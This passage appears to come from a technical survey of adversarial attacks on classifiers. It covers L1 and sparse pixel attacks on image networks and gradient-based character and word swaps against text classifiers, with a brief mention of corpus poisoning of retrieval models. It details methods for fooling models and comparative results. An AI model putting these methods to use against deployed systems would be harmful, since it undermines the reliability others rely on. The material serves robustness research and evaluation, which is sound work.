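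|L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ| ≤ ½K‖δ‖₂².

The predicted gain g·δ grows in proportion to the step's length, while the possible error grows with its square. Suppose the loss has a slope of 0.5 at one pixel value, and K is 2. Raising the pixel by 0.03 has a predicted gain of 0.015 and an error of at most 0.0009. Raising it by 0.8 has a predicted gain of 0.4 and an error of up to 0.64, so the loss might fall.

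A sparse change can also have a much smaller predicted gain than a dense change of the same length. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a 2-norm of 1.74, and turning a single black pixel white gives 1.73, so the error bound is about the same. But if every gradient entry has size m, the predicted gain is 96m for the first change and 3m for the second. A sparse attack can narrow this gap by picking pixels with larger gradients, but the predicted gain from those few entries still has to exceed the whole error.

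### Limits on the total change

A 1-norm budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. With a budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, an attacker could raise 12 values from 0 to 1 or change every value by about 0.004.

For the linearised loss, the best step uses the entire budget on the value with the largest gradient entry, because a unit of change uses the same amount of budget at every value. PGD with this step is very slow because it changes one value at a time. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, therefore designed SLIDE, which changes every value whose gradient entry is above a chosen percentile by the same amount. The top 1% is about 31 values of a CIFAR-10 image. SLIDE also skips any value already at 0 or 1 that the step would push out of range.

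*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows a further reason to spread the step over several pixels, which is that their values must stay between 0 and 1. The earlier image has pixel values (0.20, 0.50, 0.98) and gradient (0.9, −0.1, 0.4). With a 1-norm budget of 1.2, the best permitted step changes all three pixels. The first has the largest gradient entry but can rise by only 0.80, and the third has the next largest but can rise by only 0.02. The remaining 0.38 goes to lowering the second. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can move by 0.5 on average in the gradient's direction, so a budget of 12 covers slightly more than 24 values.

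The best number of values to move depends on the image and the gradient, so Croce and Hein's L1 version of Auto-PGD adjusts it during the run. The first steps move a fifth of all values. After every 4% of the steps, the attack resets the number to two thirds of how many values differ from the original image in the best point so far. If this number has hardly fallen, the attack also shortens its steps. Otherwise it returns to the longest step and restarts from the best point. The stronger version spends the first 60% of its steps in larger allowed sets, first with three times the budget and then with twice the budget, because the best points probably lie on edges and corners that are slow to reach from inside the smaller set.

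### Projecting onto both limits at once

Projecting onto a 1-norm ball shrinks every change by the same amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. The pixel range complicates this, as it does under the 2-norm. Suppose two pixels have values 0.20 and 0.90, the budget is 0.6, and a step would raise them by 0.6 and 0.8. The second pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum of 1.

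| Method | Amount subtracted | Resulting change | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the ball, then clip | 0.4 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 |
| Project onto both limits together | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.6 |

Croce and Hein prove that the two-stage method never uses more of the budget than the exact projection and often uses less, so the attack cannot reach part of the allowed set. The exact projection takes essentially the same time to compute. The pixel range matters more here than under the usual infinity-norm budgets, because a single value can move across its whole range.

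With 100 steps each, L1 Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy further than SLIDE on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 networks, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points. Better projection explains only part of this difference, since Auto-PGD also did better when both attacks used the exact projection. The twelfth network masks its gradients, and the strongest attack on it was an L1 version of Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Another network had a reported robust accuracy of 59.63%, which the L1 version of AutoAttack reduced to 7.6%.

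### Do L1 attacks need large changes?

An L1 attack may concentrate its budget on a few pixel values without needing to. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the 1-norm budget and capped the change to any single value. They ran L1 Auto-PGD, SLIDE and the fast minimum-norm attack on six ordinarily trained networks. For each of the 18 combinations, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success rate.

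That cap was never above 32/255, and in two cases it was only 2/255. The median combination kept 97% of its success while its largest change shrank by 80%. The 97% follows largely from the selection rule, so the small size of the caps is more informative. With a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, an attack has to change at least 64 values to use its whole budget. Using less of the budget does not fully explain the smaller changes. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the capped and uncapped attacks had about the same 1-norm, but the median largest change was 0.016 with a cap and 0.457 without one.

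Attacks succeeded much more often when they enforced the cap during the search. On a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, L1 Auto-PGD succeeded on 92.2% of images when it projected onto all the limits at every step, and on 46.7% when the researchers clipped its finished changes. For the fast minimum-norm attack, the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. That attack looks for changes that barely cross the decision boundary, so clipping them usually makes them fail.

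Some of the original attacks were weaker than they should have been, so retaining 95% of such a baseline is a low standard. On an ImageNet vision transformer, L1 Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped change is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed adversarial examples for at least 15% of the images.

Caps gave mixed results on networks trained to resist attack. L1 Auto-PGD kept 95% of its success with a cap of 32/255 on a network trained against L1 attacks, but no cap in the study preserved that much on two networks trained against infinity-norm attacks. This makes sense because those two networks were trained to resist small changes to every pixel. SLIDE still worked with caps on the same two networks, but its capped version also used a better projection, so its results do not isolate the effect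 of the cap.

### A few pixels, any colour

An L0 budget limits only the number of changed pixels, each of which may take any colour. The set of allowed changes is not convex. For example, with a budget of one pixel, an attacker may change either of two pixels completely but may not change both halfway. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of them, and the attacker must also choose their colours.

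Projection is still easy, because it keeps the largest changes up to the budget and undoes the rest. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) extends PGD in this way. But a new pixel is selected only if a single step changes it more than the selected pixels have already been changed. Otherwise the projection undoes the change, so the search easily gets stuck with the pixels it has already selected.

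The attack in *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) avoids this by storing colours and locations separately. Each pixel has a proposed colour change and a score, and the attack changes only the pixels with the highest scores. At each step it moves the colours by the sign of the gradient and the scores along their own gradient. Selecting the top scores is not differentiable, so the backward pass skips it, much as BPDA replaces a non-differentiable defence. One version of the attack updates colours only at the selected pixels, and another updates them everywhere so that a newly selected pixel already has a useful colour. If the selection stays the same for three steps and the attack has not succeeded, it draws new random scores. It accepts every step, even if the loss gets worse.

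*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses random search to attack a small number of pixels. It starts with randomly chosen pixels, sets each of their colour channels to 0 or 1 at random, and then repeatedly swaps some of the pixels for others. It keeps a swap only if the loss improves, and it swaps fewer pixels as the run goes on. Although it never uses a gradient, it raised the error of an ImageNet VGG network to 98.2% by changing 50 of 50,176 pixels, compared with 87.0% for the L0 version of PGD.

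Sparse PGD, which came later, is stronger than random search on some networks and weaker on others. Evaluators therefore use sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble that runs both versions of sparse PGD as well as sparse random search.

### Why accepting only improvements matters

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses an idealised example to separate choosing moves from deciding whether to keep them. An image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of them helpful, and the attacker may change 20. Each helpful pixel in the selection lowers the margin by the same amount, and the attack succeeds once the selection includes ten. The gradient gives no information about which pixels are helpful.

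If the search accepts every step, it succeeds only when a blind selection happens to contain ten helpful pixels at once. The probability is at most

C(20, 10) × (50/1024)¹⁰ ≈ 184,756 × 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten of the 20 pixels. At that rate, success takes about 70 million steps. The formula overstates the chance, and an exact count for a random selection gives about 4 in a billion, or 250 million steps.

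Now suppose the search swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements. With j helpful pixels already selected, a swap improves the margin if it drops one of the 20 − j unhelpful pixels and adds one of the 50 − j helpful pixels still outside. The probability is

(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1004.

The first helpful pixel takes 20.1 steps to find on average, and the tenth takes 44.5. Finding all ten takes about 300. The search needs so few steps because it keeps every helpful pixel it finds, so it can find them one at a time.

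The example assumes that the effects of pixels add up. This is close to true for single swaps on the networks in the paper, where the sum of the separate effects of adding and dropping a pixel correlated at 0.95 to 1.00 with the effect of the swap. But the example has no poor local maxima, because adding any missing helpful pixel improves the margin. On a real network, a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at one.

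### What the gradient is good for

A pixel has three colour channels, so changing one pixel can have a squared length of up to 3, which makes the error bound 1.5K. Adding a pixel is guaranteed to lower the margin only if the gradient predicts a fall of more than 1.5K. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures the gradient's reliability directly instead of estimating K. It stops searches partway on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks and compares the predicted changes in the margin with the true ones.

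The table gives the results before step 1,000 and the rule the paper draws from each. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means none.

| Decision | Measured reliability | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep a swap | Predicted and true gains from adding a pixel had correlations of 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet | Keep it only if the true margin falls |
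| Which pixels to add | Rank correlation of 0.06 to 0.12 on four robust ImageNet networks | Follow the gradient's ranking loosely |
| Which pixels to drop | Rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 on the same four | Follow the ranking more closely |
| What colour to give a new pixel | The gradient's signs gave the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine CIFAR-10 networks and 15% to 23% on ImageNet, against 12.5% by chance | Set each channel to 0 or 1 by the sign, and spend no further steps on colours |
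| Whether to try a pixel again | The rankings do not change until the search accepts a swap | Wait until then |

The pixels ranked as the best to add were sometimes the worst. On one robust ImageNet ResNet-50, adding a pixel from the top 0.1% of the ranking was predicted to lower the margin by 0.079 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.053. The loss was least linear in the pixels with the largest gradients. The error bound does not explain why the ranking of pixels to drop was much more reliable, since undoing a change moves a pixel as far as making it did.

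The attack rescales the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then picks pixels with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where a larger T makes the choice follow the ranking more loosely. For additions T is 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above the mean is 1.6 times as likely to be picked as an average one. For removals T is 1, and the factor is 7.4. As T grows, the choice approaches that of sparse random search, so a misleading gradient slows the search by only a limited factor.

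The resulting attack, gradient-guided random search, starts with random pixels and colours. Each step swaps some pixels for others according to these rules, swapping fewer as the run goes on. A step takes one forward and one backward pass, which the paper counts as three units because a backward pass takes about twice as much work as a forward pass. By this measure, sparse-AutoAttack uses up to seven units per iteration, three for each version of sparse PGD and one for random search.

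### Results on 18 settings

The main comparison covers 13 CIFAR-10 settings and five ImageNet networks, with 10,000 steps for each attack. The table shows robust accuracy for six of these cases. The budget is 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. The second column gives the better result from sparse PGD's two versions.

| Network | Sparse PGD | Sparse random search | Sparse-AutoAttack | Gradient-guided search |
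|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, infinity-norm training (Gowal) | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm training (Sehwag) | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on sparse PGD | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sparse PGD with TRADES | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, robust transformer | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

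Gradient-guided search was significantly stronger than the whole ensemble on eight settings and significantly weaker on one, shown in the second row. The difference was not significant on the other nine. In timed runs on three CIFAR-10 networks, gradient-guided search was 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than running all three members of the ensemble in full. The ensemble is still useful, because on CIFAR-10 it broke 263 images that gradient-guided search missed, while gradient-guided search broke 455 that the ensemble missed.

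The new attack weakened most when it accepted every swap instead of only improvements, with robust accuracy rising by 9.1 to 29.2 points on the ten settings tested. Replacing the gradient's colours with random ones raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points on five CIFAR-10 settings, in a slightly earlier version of the attack, and choosing pixels uniformly raised it by 0.5 to 1.3. Sparse PGD also accepts every step, but it beat the accept-everything variant on all ten settings, so its gradual updates must make bad steps less damaging than random swaps do. The results therefore do not prove that accepting every step is sparse PGD's main weakness.

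On the two networks trained on sparse PGD, the gradient's rankings had negative correlations for both adding and dropping pixels, so gradient-guided search should have had no advantage over sparse random search. It had almost none on the first network, but on the TRADES version it was still 3.4 points stronger, which the measurements don't explain. Measurements of single moves may therefore miss some of what the gradient contributes to a long search.

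### Swapping one token for another

An attacker cannot change text by arbitrarily small amounts, because a token (a character, a word or part of a word) is either in the text or not. A classifier represents each token as a vector, and the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to that vector, but most points between two tokens' vectors do not correspond to any text.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, nevertheless use the gradient to estimate the effect of a swap. They write each character as a list with one entry per symbol of the alphabet, where the entry for the character is 1 and all others are 0. Swapping a for b lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

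∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a.

If the two derivatives are 0.9 and 0.2, the estimated gain is 0.7. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every possible swap, which is 13,800 swaps in a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 symbols.

To choose several swaps, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each one, ranks the sequences of swaps by the sum of their estimated gains, and keeps a fixed number of the best. With ten sequences and eight swaps, this takes about 80 forward and backward passes on the 200-character text. Measuring the true loss of every candidate would take about 1.1 million forward passes.

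The estimates were good enough for HotFlip to fool a four-topic news classifier on more than 90% of the texts with at most 10% of the characters changed, even when a success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic. Training on HotFlip's swaps reduced the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%. Training on small changes to the character vectors, which do not correspond to real text, reduced it only to 87.4%.

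Whole words were much harder to swap without changing the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have a similar vector to the original and the same part of speech, among other conditions. With one or two swaps, they found adversarial examples for only 2% of correctly classified film reviews. The low success rate may be due more to these restrictions than to any difficulty in the search.

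*Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) applies the same estimate to text classifiers. Its method replaces a word with a neutral mask token, computes the gradient there, and uses it to estimate the effect of every possible replacement. Each masked sentence needs only one gradient, but the estimate still has to be accurate over the whole distance from the mask to the new word.

A token swap cannot be made smaller to reduce the error in a gradient-based estimate of the loss, so later attacks use the estimate only to shortlist candidates. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) measures the true loss for the 50 most promising tokens at each position and takes the best. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of language-model robustness, also tests a shortlist of 50.

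In text retrieval, *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) found that the gradient's first choice was the best swap 9% of the time, and that the best swap was among its first ten choices 58% of the time. The gradient is very informative, since a random guess from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens would be right once in 30,000 tries. But the results also suggest that the shortlist matters, because an attacker who used only the gradient's first choice would usually miss the best swap.

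*ADAPT* (2026), which searches for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model, found that token swaps proposed by the gradient were almost equally likely to be improvements whether they ranked high or low, though the higher-ranked swaps accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. Among tokens sampled from the whole vocabulary, those the gradient favoured were more likely to be improvements. In *ADAPT*'s setting, the gradient was more useful for narrowing the vocabulary than for choosing among the tokens that remained.
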